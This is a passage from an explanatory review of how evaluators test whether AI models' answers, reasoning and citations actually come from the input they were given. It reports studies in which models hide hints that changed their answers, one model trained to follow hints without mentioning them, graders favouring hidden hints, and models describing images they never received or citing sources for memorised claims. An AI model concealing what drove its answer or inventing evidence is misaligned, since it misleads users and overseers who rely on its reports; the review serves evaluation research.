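Another way to make memory useless is to ask about things that never happened. For *RepLiQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) hired people to write roughly 18,000 documents on imaginary people, places and events, with about 90,000 questions. One document describes a ransomware attack on the fictional Greenfield University. About a fifth of the questions have no answer in the documents, so the test also measures whether models abstain. Monteiro and colleagues released the documents in five batches over a year to delay their use in training.

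*RepLiQA* compared 18 models on its first batch of invented documents and on TriviaQA, an older test based on real documents. All of the models did worse on the invented documents. When several of them answered the questions without any documents, their scores barely changed on TriviaQA but fell sharply on *RepLiQA*. This confirms that a model needs the documents to do well on *RepLiQA*.

The gap between the two tests is weaker evidence that models rely on memory when they have a document, because the tests differ in more than how familiar the material is. The invented documents might be longer, or their questions harder. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to another comparison of real and invented material in *MemoReason*.

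They avoided the problem by making fictitious copies of real documents. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, wrote 12 questions for each, and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones. The structure of each document and the reasoning each question required stayed the same.

The effect was small. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.7% of the questions correctly with the real documents and 92.3% with the fictitious ones. Across nine models, overall accuracy fell by 1.3 to 5.3 points, though one small model lost 15.7 points on one type of question. A small drop in accuracy can still be a large relative increase in errors, as with Claude, whose error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%.

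When models failed reasoning questions whose answers had changed, they gave the original answer only 1–3% of the time. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiar material helps models reason, but models rarely just recite what they remember.

However, the test did little to prompt models to recall real facts, since a question about an invented space programme does not mention Apollo. When the researchers replaced only some of the names and numbers, accuracy fell as the share replaced approached half, then partly recovered as it rose further. Mixing real and invented facts seems to reduce accuracy more than using only invented ones.

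### Documents that contradict known facts

A document that contradicts what the model learned in training is a harder test. Ming and colleagues took multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren and had a language model write a document supporting a false answer to each. One question was why a tree branch floats on water, and its document supported the answer that wood is magnetic. They instructed the models being tested to use only the information in the document, so "wood is magnetic" was the right answer.

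GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly without a document. With the false documents, it gave the answer they supported only 47.5% of the time, compared with 95% for people on a sample. None of the models Ming and colleagues tested is newer than September 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, found a much weaker effect. They asked nine newer open-weight models to turn short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak topics into sentences. Some of the lists were true and others false. An LLM judge rated how faithful each text was to its list from 1 to 5, and the ratings averaged 4.49 for true lists and 4.44 for false ones.

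With a different judge, which agreed less with human ratings, the gap was 0.18 instead of 0.05. An evaluator who used only that judge would have greatly overestimated how much the models resisted false information.

The two studies are hard to compare because restating a fact is easier than using it to answer a question, and because the models may often not have known that the Czech and Slovak facts were false. Even the largest models could tell true, false and fictional lists apart only about half the time, compared with a third of the time by guessing.

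A model can also fail to follow a new input because it has not worked out what the input implies. Qwen2.5-72B answered 81.7% of questions correctly when O'Brien and colleagues stated the new rule of arithmetic and gave no examples, but 51.3% when it had to infer the rule from 512 examples. Models given few examples tended to use ordinary arithmetic. As the number of examples grew, they increasingly made new kinds of mistakes while trying to apply the unfamiliar rules.

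### When a model is right to object

One of Kochelka and colleagues' lists dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true date. Another list gave 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, and the model rejected that date because Kryl had not been born yet. Both replies broke the instruction to use only the data provided, so Kochelka and colleagues were right to count them as unfaithful.

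The same behaviour would be desirable in other settings. For example, if a hospital leaflet gives a dose ten times too high, an assistant that repeats it passes the swapped-input test but could kill someone.

The instructions therefore have to specify whether the document takes priority over general knowledge. If it does, the old answer is an error. If the model may also use general knowledge, no answer is consistent with both that knowledge and a false document, so the best reply is to report the conflict.

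Clear instructions may not be enough. When Kochelka and colleagues told the models to treat the data as authoritative and not to correct it, the average rating changed by only 0.012. But the ratings were already high, so they had little room to improve.

Evaluators should also distinguish replies that report a conflict from those that give the old answer without comment when they count results. A model must have read the date 1848 to object to it, but one that writes 1620 without comment may have either rejected 2013 or never read it.

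### How an edit can spoil the test

An edit can leave traces of the old answer, such as the "two months" in the lease. An edited image may have visible seams, and a model might react to the seams instead of the medical finding. Using a different, unedited image avoids seams but changes many other things.

Edits can also produce implausible cases. If a question describes a young woman and the new X-ray shows an elderly man's chest, a model would be justified in not relying on the X-ray. Tighidet and colleagues wrote rules to prevent such problems in their documents. For example, the numbers of injured and dead had to add up to the total casualties, and nobody could live to 800. An AI agent drafted the rules, questions and answers, and 15 people checked them and corrected almost half of the question-and-answer pairs. The work took about two hours per document.

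Even a plausible edit can change how difficult a question is, since unfamiliar names may be harder to keep track of. Questions whose answers stay the same after the edit can serve as a control. Tighidet and colleagues tested nine models on reasoning questions, and only three did significantly worse with the fictitious documents when the answers stayed the same, while all nine did when the answers changed. Harder documents therefore probably do not explain the whole drop in performance.

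Passing the test shows that a model used some part of the input that changed, but that may not be the part the evaluator meant to test. A model that detects pneumonia from a portable X-ray machine's label, as in the earlier example, would pass because swapping the whole X-ray also swaps the label. To catch it, the evaluator would have to change the lungs in the image while keeping the label the same.

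## Can evaluators tell in advance whether the input determines the answer?

A sufficiency label describes a question and its input, whereas blind runs and swapped-input tests measure what a model does. The evaluator has to obtain the label before anyone looks at a model's answer, because a labeller who knows the answer is right may see support for it that isn't there.

With these labels, an evaluator can count the correct answers that the input did not support. The labels can come from a program, experts or another model.

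### Trying every possible value

Bronder used tables small enough for a program to label. Each table listed five candidates, and the model had to say which one qualified, if exactly one did. One field was missing, and the program tried every allowed value for it, as in the permit example.

The instructions said that a missing value meant "unknown, not false" and told the model not to assume anything. The model could look up the missing value with a tool or reply that no answer was established.

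Bronder completed each table in two ways. In one version, the missing value left a single qualifying candidate. In the other, a second candidate also qualified, so naming the first was wrong. The visible table was identical in both, so a model could not distinguish them without looking up the missing value. The first experiment tested Qwen3-32B on 64 such tables.

| What the model did | Cases | Correct | Supported |
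|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the missing value | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Replied that no answer was established | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Named a candidate without looking | 21 | 11 | 0 |
| Total | 64 | 54 | 43 |

Checking only the answers would give a score of 84%, although the evidence supported only 67% of them. One in five of the correct answers was a lucky guess. When the program then supplied the missing value in the 21 unsupported cases, the model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 right ones.

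In a larger experiment with new tables, Qwen3-32B made 33 unsupported claims in 512 responses. Its reasoning for one of them included the point that a candidate called Emma would also qualify if her missing value were "yes", but the model left her out because nobody had confirmed the value, and answered "Lucas".

Bronder resumed the conversation just after each of the 33 claims, with three different tool replies. The model withdrew every claim when the tool supplied a value that ruled it out, and kept every claim when the value supported it. It also kept every claim when the tool sent a reply of the same length with no value. The new information therefore caused the withdrawals, since an extra chance to reconsider had no effect.

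Google's Gemma 4 made no unsupported claims in its 512 responses, because it looked up the value every time. It may have recognised that it needed the value, or it may use any tool it is offered. Testing it on complete tables would have distinguished these explanations, but Bronder did not run that test.

These experiments show that a program can separate lucky answers from supported ones, but they don't show how common lucky answers are elsewhere. One author ran them, using artificial tasks and two models with fixed settings. Even for the same model, Qwen3-32B, the rate of unsupported claims fell from 33% in the first experiment to 6% in the larger one.

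Enumeration can work even when several facts are missing. A program can almost instantly check all 1,024 ways of filling in ten missing yes-or-no fields. Enumeration isn't possible for a patient's history, because nobody can list everything that might be missing from it.

### Asking experts

For ordinary documents and images, evaluators can ask experts. Gu and colleagues had three board-certified clinicians rate several medical benchmarks on ten criteria. The clinicians agreed most (kappa 0.90) on whether someone could answer correctly without looking at the image, which they rated "yes", "maybe" or "no". They agreed least (kappa 0.67) on how closely someone would have to study the images.

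The clinicians rated whole benchmarks, so the 0.90 is based on a handful of ratings from each of them. It also doesn't show how well they would agree about individual questions, which a sufficiency label requires. A benchmark rated "maybe" could contain many questions that need the image and many that don't.

Even a perfect kappa would not show that a question is free of hidden cues, because the raters may all have overlooked the same ones. A clinician considers whether the text gives enough medical information for a diagnosis. She is unlikely to notice that question writers favour certain wordings, and she cannot see whether a model memorised the question in training.

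Clinicians had agreed that each of the 175 image-dependent questions needed its image, and the researchers tried to exclude any with cues in the text, but GPT-5 still answered 66 correctly without the images, much better than chance. The clinicians could still be right, because they judged whether the text established the diagnosis, and a model can find the right option by other means when it doesn't. If their labels are right, the text supported none of those 66 answers.

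An expert can justify the label "insufficient" by describing a second answer that also fits the input. There is no equally simple way to prove that an input is sufficient, because an expert who finds no second answer may have missed one. Wrong "sufficient" labels are therefore harder to catch, and experts are prone to them because they fill gaps in the input from their own knowledge.

### Asking another model

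Experts are too slow and expensive to label thousands of questions, so Joren and colleagues automated the labelling. They call a context sufficient if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in it. The labeller doesn't need an answer key. It may combine facts in up to four steps, but may not invent a connection. For example, a text that says where Bob's mother was born does not establish where Bob was born. The text would be sufficient if it also said that his mother was Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

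Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult examples by hand and compared several automatic methods with their labels. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, matching 93% of the labels when its instructions included one worked example. Checking whether the known answer appeared in the text matched 81% of them.

The published figures imply that Gemini mislabeled four sufficient contexts as insufficient and four insufficient contexts as sufficient. The first four were 7.5% of the 53 contexts it labeled insufficient. Errors at that rate could account for only a small part of the 35–62% of questions that models answered correctly from documents labeled insufficient.

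Joren and colleagues looked at these correct answers and found several explanations:

- Some questions had only two possible answers, such as which of two bands has more members.
- Some were ambiguous, and the model guessed the intended meaning.
- In others, the documents supplied one fact and the model supplied another. One question asked who first voiced the character from the series behind the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The documents said that Walt Disney had voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model had to work out that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series.
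- The model already knew the answer from training.

The researchers think prior knowledge explains most of the correct answers. But even after they removed the questions that models could answer without any documents, models still got many of the rest right, so the other explanations matter too.

The list also includes questions that require too many steps, such as how many cyclists won three particular races in the same year. If the documents contain the full lists of winners, they determine the answer, even if working it out is tedious. Calling the documents insufficient confuses difficulty with missing information. An evaluator looking for unsupported answers should distinguish the two.

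### Shortcuts that produce bad labels

Many benchmarks list the documents known to contain each answer. If a system retrieves none of them, evaluators often assume that it lacked the information and should have abstained. Kochergin and Konovalov tested this assumption in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026), using 858 questions and four search methods.

When a method found none of the documents that the benchmark listed as relevant, LLM judges decided that the documents it did find contained the answer 28% of the time for the weakest method and 72% for the strongest. For a question about glucose meters, the system found a passage that contained the answer. The benchmark listed that document as irrelevant, although the same passage appeared word for word in a document it listed as relevant. A model that read the passage and answered correctly would lose points for not abstaining.

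Excluding documents that contained only part of the answer, the "insufficient" label was right 68% of the time for the weakest search method and 10% for the strongest. Much of this drop occurs because a good search method rarely returns insufficient documents, so the mistaken labels outnumber the correct ones. An evaluation that uses these labels with a strong search method would still reward mostly mistaken abstentions.

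To check whether the LLM judges had been too generous, Kochergin and Konovalov had a small model answer the questions from the documents. It correctly answered 62–67% of the questions where a judge had found the answer in supposedly insufficient documents, but only 23–30% where the judge agreed that the documents were insufficient. With no documents, it almost always abstained, as instructed. The judges' labels were therefore informative, though far from perfect.

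Another shortcut is to assume that documents are sufficient if they closely match the question. Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, checked 135 questions about Mexican financial rules whose documents had passed a matching test. For 35 questions, the documents lacked at least one fact needed for the answer. At least one model answered nine of these correctly anyway, apparently from memory.

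Seven of eleven models correctly answered all 98 questions that had complete evidence, and the worst answered 95. On 56 other questions, for which the search had found no documents, the eleven models' accuracy ranged from 33.9% to 89.3%. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models still differed, but mainly where the evidence was missing.

The way Hu and colleagues made their labels could have exaggerated the near-perfect scores. The labellers were LLM agents that could see the answers from four earlier test runs and whether a judge had marked them correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-27B both failed the same sixteen questions, and the agents attributed every one of those failures to the evidence, the answer key or the question. They may have been right, but a labeller who knows which questions the models failed may look harder for defects in them. Removing those questions would then push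 the remaining scores towards 100%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and no human expert has checked the labels.

### Questions that should go unanswered

An evaluator can also include questions known to be unanswerable from the input and count how often a model abstains. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, which together contain more than 35,000 such questions. In one, a dog is prescribed 5 mg of medicine per kilogram, and the model has to work out the dose without being told the dog's weight. The researchers made some of the maths and science questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final sentence.

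Most of the 20 models tested often answered when they should have abstained, and larger models were hardly better. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were based on. These two sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can internally detect that a problem is unsolvable without reporting this to the user.

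A model may have memorized a famous problem, so it can have the answer even after evaluators delete part of the text. Qwen, for example, restored missing parts of MATH-500 problems. The model should still abstain or point out the gap, because the input does not contain the missing information.

The *AbstentionBench* models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from half of a set of medical exam questions and told five models that they could abstain. The models still chose a wrong option 55–81% of the time on one set and 53–82% on another. A prompt that encouraged caution lowered the average from about 70% to 48%.

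Removing the correct option is different from removing the information that determines the answer. When only the option is removed, the patient's details may still determine the diagnosis. The test shows whether a model will reject a set of wrong options, but not whether it notices that information about the patient is missing.

Handler and colleagues came closer to testing that with open-ended health questions that doctors had judged to need more context. Models gave unwarranted guidance 73–96% of the time when nothing suggested danger, but only 5–36% of the time when the situation looked urgent. The models seem to have responded more to signs of danger than to missing information.

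### Abstaining often is not enough

A model that abstains on every question gets a perfect score on the unanswerable ones. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes an evaluation with 8,220 prompts from *AbstentionBench*, of which 44.7% were unanswerable. A model that always abstained would be wrong to do so on the other 55.3%. Evaluators therefore need to compare how often a model abstains on answerable and unanswerable questions.

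In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested models on two versions of each of 194 questions based on Arctic research, one with the correct option and one without it. Models could abstain on either version. When the correct option was present, abstention ranged from 0% to 63% across models. Removing it raised abstention by only five percentage points on average.

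The best model chose the right response 54.1% of the time, barely better than the 50% it would have got by always abstaining. But the models had to answer without the research papers, and a model that has no information about a study's findings cannot detect that the correct one is missing from the options. The result may therefore reflect limited knowledge of Arctic science as much as an inability to recognise when to abstain.

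Some current models do much better when they can examine the evidence themselves. In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models decades of satellite data and asked how places had changed. For 12 of the questions, the data had too few clear observations to support a conclusion. The researchers identified these questions by counting observations and measuring cloud cover, without looking at any model's answers. Each model tried each question three times.

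The table compares abstention on those questions with abstention on answerable questions about what was on the ground, such as whether a forest had burned.

| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient | Abstained when the question was answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 runs | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 runs | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 of 36 runs | 40.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 runs | 0.0% |

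The last column shows that Opus 5.5 was much better at telling the two kinds of question apart, although the first three models look about equally good on the questions with insufficient evidence. GPT-6 Astra often gave up early, usually without looking at an image. Of the questions GPT-6 Astra declined in all three attempts, Opus 5.5 answered nearly half correctly every time.

Ten of the twelve models abstained in at least 30 of the 36 runs, a far better result than in the medical tests. The tasks are too different for this to show that models have improved. Every answer field in the satellite test explicitly accepted "insufficient evidence", and a shortage of clear images is easier to detect than a missing symptom. The satellite test also had only twelve questions.

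A model's confidence doesn't reliably show whether it has the information needed to answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) finds that recognising that an answer may be wrong and recognising that a question is unanswerable require different signals. A model may be unsure about a hard sum even when it has all the numbers, or confident about a diagnosis from an X-ray it never received.

### Why two labels are too few

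Suppose a 70-year-old woman has a fever and a cough that brings up phlegm, and her X-ray is missing. Gu and colleagues describe a model that diagnoses pneumonia because these symptoms often occur together in its training data, and they call this shortcut learning. But a doctor may properly infer the same thing before the X-ray arrives. It would be wrong to present pneumonia as confirmed, or to credit the model with having read the X-ray.

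A label of "sufficient" or "insufficient" has no good place for this case. Three labels work better:

- **Determined:** the input and the permitted knowledge leave only one possible answer. The model should give it.
- **Made probable:** other answers remain possible, but one is likely enough to pass a threshold fixed in advance. The model should give that answer and say that it is only probable.
- **Left open:** no answer passes the threshold. The model should abstain or ask for what is missing.

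If 80% of similar patients have pneumonia (an invented figure), the diagnosis counts as probable at a threshold of 75% but not at one of 90%. The evaluator also has to state what knowledge is permitted, because that can change the label.

| Permitted knowledge | Label for "Does she have pneumonia?" |
|---|---|
| Only the patient's file | Left open |
| The file and general medical knowledge, with a 75% threshold | Made probable |
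| The file and a note that every patient in the set has pneumonia | Determined |

Whether the input determines the answer also depends on how the question is worded. An input can determine the answer to "What is the most likely diagnosis?" without determining the answer to "What is the diagnosis?" Many multiple-choice tests use the second wording but give the model no way to indicate that its answer is only probable. If the model chooses pneumonia, an evaluator can't tell whether it offered that answer as a reasonable estimate or as an established fact.

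Kochergin and Konovalov, like Hu and colleagues, also use a label with three values, but their middle value, "partial", means that a document contains some of the required facts. A document can contain nine of ten required facts and still not narrow down the answer at all, as with the permit table that was missing one entry.

A middle label also makes agreement harder. Kochergin and Konovalov's two main LLM judges had a kappa of 0.74 when both chose "yes" or "no", but only 0.44 with "partial" included. Labellers would probably disagree about "made probable" as well, especially without a stated threshold and an agreed source for the probabilities.

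Permitted knowledge also includes whether a list is complete. When a patient's allergy list does not mention penicillin, a model can conclude that she has no known penicillin allergy only if the list covers all her known allergies. Otherwise the answer is unknown. *ClosureBench* (2026) tests this by varying only the stated assumption about completeness, which can change the right answer from "unknown" to "false".

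Two fixed strategies scored 70% and 90% on the individual questions in *ClosureBench*, but neither got all three versions right for any of the 192 scenarios in which the assumption mattered. Scoring related questions together exposed both strategies, as it did with the opposite pairs of photographs.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) reports that three models could not reliably tell whether the evidence justified answering "no" or left the answer unknown. With a simple prompt, they answered "no" without enough evidence more often than they answered "unknown" when "no" was justified. Stating the rules explicitly made all three more accurate. Encouraging them to abstain reduced the unjustified "no" answers, but made them answer "unknown" more often when the evidence was complete.

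## Do a model's stated reasoning and citations show where its answer came from?

Even when the input is sufficient, a model may have got its answer elsewhere. Many models write out their reasoning or cite sources, but these may not show how they reached the answer. Experts can check whether an explanation is true and supports the answer. To find out whether it describes where the answer came from, evaluators have to change something the model was given and see how it responds.

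### Three questions about an explanation

Suppose a model diagnoses a collapsed lung and explains that the X-ray shows a thin white line near the chest wall, with no lung markings beyond it. A grader can ask three questions:

- Are the steps true? The X-ray may or may not show such a line.
- Do they support the answer? A line like this is a standard sign of a collapsed lung, so here they do.
- Did they produce the answer? The model may have relied on the line, or it may have guessed from the patient's sudden chest pain and then described the line that ought to be there.

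A radiologist who has the X-ray can judge whether the steps in a model's stated reasoning are true and support the diagnosis, but not whether they produced it, because the model could have written the same steps even if it reached the diagnosis another way. The physicians who found flaws in GPT-4V's explanations for correct answers were also checking its descriptions and logic, and could not see where the answers came from.

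A false explanation can still describe how the model got its answer. For example, a model may mistake a fold of skin on an X-ray for the edge of a collapsed lung and base its diagnosis on that. A model that never used the X-ray can also give a true explanation.

### Working backwards from the answer

A model can work backwards from an answer to describe input it never received. For example, people with sarcoidosis often have enlarged lymph nodes on both sides of the chest. A model that picks sarcoidosis from a patient's age and race, without being given an X-ray, can still write that the X-ray shows these enlarged nodes and cite them as evidence for the diagnosis. The finding fits the diagnosis, so a reader can't tell from the text that the X-ray was missing.

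When Asadi and colleagues withheld images, the models often didn't mention the shortcuts they might have used and instead described an image that would support their answer. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to diagnose each of five kinds of missing medical image, it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. Heart attacks and melanoma were among the common diagnoses.

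The small text-only model that outscored radiologists on chest X-ray questions also wrote explanations comparable to the benchmark's reference ones, and some were indistinguishable from them. Its descriptions of X-rays can only have come from the questions and its training.

A model's description of an image is evidence that it received one only if it would be less likely to write a description without an image. Suppose a model always describes the image when it has one, and describes one 60% of the time when it has none, which is roughly the rate Asadi and colleagues found for missing images. If an evaluator starts with a 50% chance that the model had an image, reading a description raises that to 1 / (1 + 0.6), or 62.5%. The probability that the model used the image is lower, because a model can receive an image and answer without using it.

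Chacón Sartori argues that training encourages explanations that people find compelling, not necessarily those most likely to be true. In one of the two engineering tasks he studied, models often made changes that worked while being wrong about why.

### Planted hints

Researchers can test whether a model reports what influenced its answer by introducing the influence themselves. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and kept the cases where the model switched to the answer the hint suggested. An LLM judge then decided whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's effect.

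In one example, the model had to name the culture once known as the temple-mound builders. Without a hint, it correctly answered "Mississippian". When the prompt added that a Stanford professor favoured "Hohokam", it switched to that answer. In one version of its reasoning, the model wrote that Mississippian seemed the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it stated only that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds. Someone who read only the second version would have no reason to suspect that the professor's view had influenced the answer.

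The table shows how often models acknowledged the hints that had changed their answers. The first three columns cover *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Hint | Qwen (QwQ) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the option, as in earlier examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
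| A long argument for the option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer the model had supposedly given already | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The reasoning models acknowledged hints much more often, but even DeepSeek-R1 left out the professor's opinion in 41% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer. When a user asked "Are you sure?", almost no model cited the question as the reason it changed its answer. An explanation that doesn't mention a hint is therefore poor evidence that the model ignored it.

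The true rates may be slightly higher. Models changed their answers 1–5% of the time without any hint, so the hint probably did not cause a few of the switches. The judge was also strict, and did not count a model as acknowledging the hint if it only repeated the professor's opinion.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Depending on the model, they acknowledged 39.7% to 89.9% of the hints that influenced their answers. Young also searched for keywords suggesting that a model had noticed the hint. These appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final replies. A keyword doesn't prove that the model admitted relying on the hint, but the difference suggests that a grader who sees only the final reply will miss most of the admissions.

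Training can teach a model to use a hint without mentioning it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model trained on arithmetic problems with hints that were correct 75% of the time. The model could score about 75% by copying the hints, and it increasingly followed the wrong ones while rarely mentioning them. Four changes to the training made the model mention the hints much more often.

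Graders may add to the problem if they prefer tidy explanations. Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to score pairs of replies to the same question, one that acknowledged the hint and one that hid it. GPT-4o tended to give higher scores to the replies that hid the hint. Training a model on such scores would reward it for leaving out the real reason for its answer.

### Why correct hints are harder to interpret

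In July 2026, researchers published a similar test of thirty models, including ten versions of Claude. Every model acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from the design of the test.

A hint can change a model's answer only if it suggests an option the model did not choose without the hint. A correct hint is therefore informative only on questions the model first got wrong, which left most models with between 11 and 83 usable questions per benchmark. If the model then answers correctly, it may have followed the hint, or it may have solved the question on its second attempt, in which case there is no use of the hint to disclose.

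The researchers checked for this by asking each question five times without hints. The models got about 41% of them right at least once. Leaving those questions out reduced the median gap to 19 points.

Correct hints are also harder to judge. A model might mention a correct hint and then give a sound argument for the same option, so the judge can't tell whether the hint mattered. This happens less with wrong hints, because a sound argument would not lead to a wrong option. When the researchers counted any mention of the hint, whether or not the model seemed to rely on it, the median gap was 21 points.

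The gap remained for all thirty models after each of these checks, so models probably leave out correct hints more often than incorrect ones. This matters for answer-checking evaluations because a leaked answer is usually a correct hint. But the size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers also found that two LLM judges gave very different rates for the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts. Many of the newest models show users only a summary of their reasoning.

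*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models also give misleading explanations on ordinary questions, without artificially planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to a question and its reverse, with a different argument for each. For example, it might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether the second is longer than the first. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and a preference for answering "yes" could explain both answers.

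### Removing the X-ray

An explanation becomes much better evidence when someone tests what it implies. *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical licensing question about a patient whose symptoms, including a cough, fitted either bacterial pneumonia or a blocked artery in the lung. GPT-4V correctly chose pulmonary infarction, the death of lung tissue after such a blockage. It explained that the X-ray showed a Hampton hump, a shadow at the edge of the lung that suggests infarction. More than 70% of students had answered the question wrong on their first try.

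If GPT-4V relied on the hump, its confidence in infarction should have fallen without the X-ray. When Yang and colleagues removed the X-ray, GPT-4V's answer changed to bacterial pneumonia, though it still included infarction as a possibility.

This shows much more than the explanation alone could, but it is a single case. Models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason, so an evaluator should repeat the question several times with and without the X-ray. Removing the whole X-ray also doesn't show that the hump in particular mattered. A more precise test would edit out only the hump and, as a control, separately edit something the explanation did not mention. If only the first edit changed the answer, the explanation would have identified the right part of the image.

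Yang and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4V consistently takes the image into account, because more than 80% of its explanations interpreted the image. This evidence is much weaker, because models also interpret images they never received. Nor did the interpretations indicate that GPT-4V had read the image well, since they appeared in 80 of the 95 explanations for correct answers and 51 of the 55 for wrong ones.

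### Citations added afterwards

Many systems retrieve documents, answer from them and cite them. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also influenced what the model wrote. A model can write from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cite a document that happens to agree. The citation is correct but not faithful. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalization*.

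Some systems always write an answer first and then search for a source for each claim. *EXPERTQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested several of these systems and calls their citations "naturally unfaithful". The citations can still help a reader check a fact, but they don't show where the model got it.

It is harder to tell where an answer came from when the model is given the documents before it answers. Wallat and colleagues took short phrases that Command R+ had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them to the end of other documents. A bare phrase supports no claim about penguins, so it doesn't justify a citation. The model still cited the altered document for the phrase 12% of the time when the document was random, 57% when the model had identified it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

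The experiment shows that Command R+ often matches citations to words. The 57% applies only to documents that the researchers altered, so it doesn't measure how often the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. A model could also use one document to write its answer and then mistakenly cite another.

### How many cited claims come from memory

Abbas, Zia and Windridge measured this more directly in *Cited but Unused* (2026) with a swapped-input test. They picked a number, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original number, they counted the claim as coming from memory.

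Six fairly small models answered factual questions, and between 1.2% and 15.7% of their claims, depending on the model, came from memory rather than the passages provided. The four largest models cited a source for 89–100% of their claims from memory, about as often as for their other claims, so a citation did not indicate that a claim came from the passages.

The rate depends on how far the false number is from the true one. The table shows results for the two models that Abbas and colleagues tested at all three distances.

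| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model can reasonably reject an absurd date, and the test would then count its answer as coming from memory even though it had read the passage. The smallest change to the date therefore probably gives the best estimate. The first version of the test also overstated the problem because it left passage titles unchanged. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in its text, and a model could take 2016 from the title. Correcting this roughly halved the rates.

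Abbas and colleagues then tried software that checks whether a passage supports a claim. It could not tell claims the model had remembered from the others, with an average AUROC of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. They argue that such checks can't work in principle, because a model that answers from memory picks a source that agrees with its answer.

That is true of ordinary passages, which contain the original number. But the edited passages had a different number, so a careful reader would have noticed that they contradicted the claim. The software's failure there shows that it overlooks changed numbers, which is a separate weakness.

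The best detectors compared how readily a model would produce the number with and without the passages. They did better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.79, but mainly detected whether the model already knew the number. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original numbers without any passages, but for 191 of those it followed the edited passages instead of relying on what it knew. Even when the detectors performed best, fewer than half of the claims they flagged came from memory.

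These figures apply to models with at most 14 billion parameters. The rate tended to rise with size among the Qwen models, but this experiment doesn't show whether it keeps rising in much larger ones.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also study the numbers that a model computes while it answers. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and gave it either a document containing the answer or an irrelevant one. They then copied some of these numbers from one run into the other to see which ones affected whether the model added a citation.

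Whether the model cited a document depended heavily on a name, such as "Uganda", appearing in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. When they amplified by 20% the parts of the model involved in citing, it added more than 90% of the citations it had missed, and the correctness of its answers barely changed.

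Citing and answering therefore seem to be partly separate processes in this model, so it could attach a citation to a memorized answer. The evidence doesn't show how often this happens, and it comes from one small model and very short questions.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs that a model had an image but did not rely on it. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something about a reply from the model's internal activity. To train one, the researchers needed examples of replies that did and did not rely on the image, but nobody can tell these apart by reading them.

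As a substitute, they asked each question with and without its image and compared the replies. If both replies gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the one given with the image "mirage-like". If the model said it could not answer without the image, they labelled the reply given with the image "non-mirage-like". They left out the cases in between.

A probe might learn to predict these labels from the topic or wording. To prevent this, Ben-Levi and colleagues had another model rephrase each question four times. They kept pairs in which one phrasing produced a mirage-like reply and the other did not, so the two replies came from the same image and nearly the same question. As a control, they trained a simple classifier that used only the words of the replies. The table shows the accuracy of the probe and the classifier, both trained on these pairs, for a 32-billion-parameter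 Qwen model on each benchmark.

| | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
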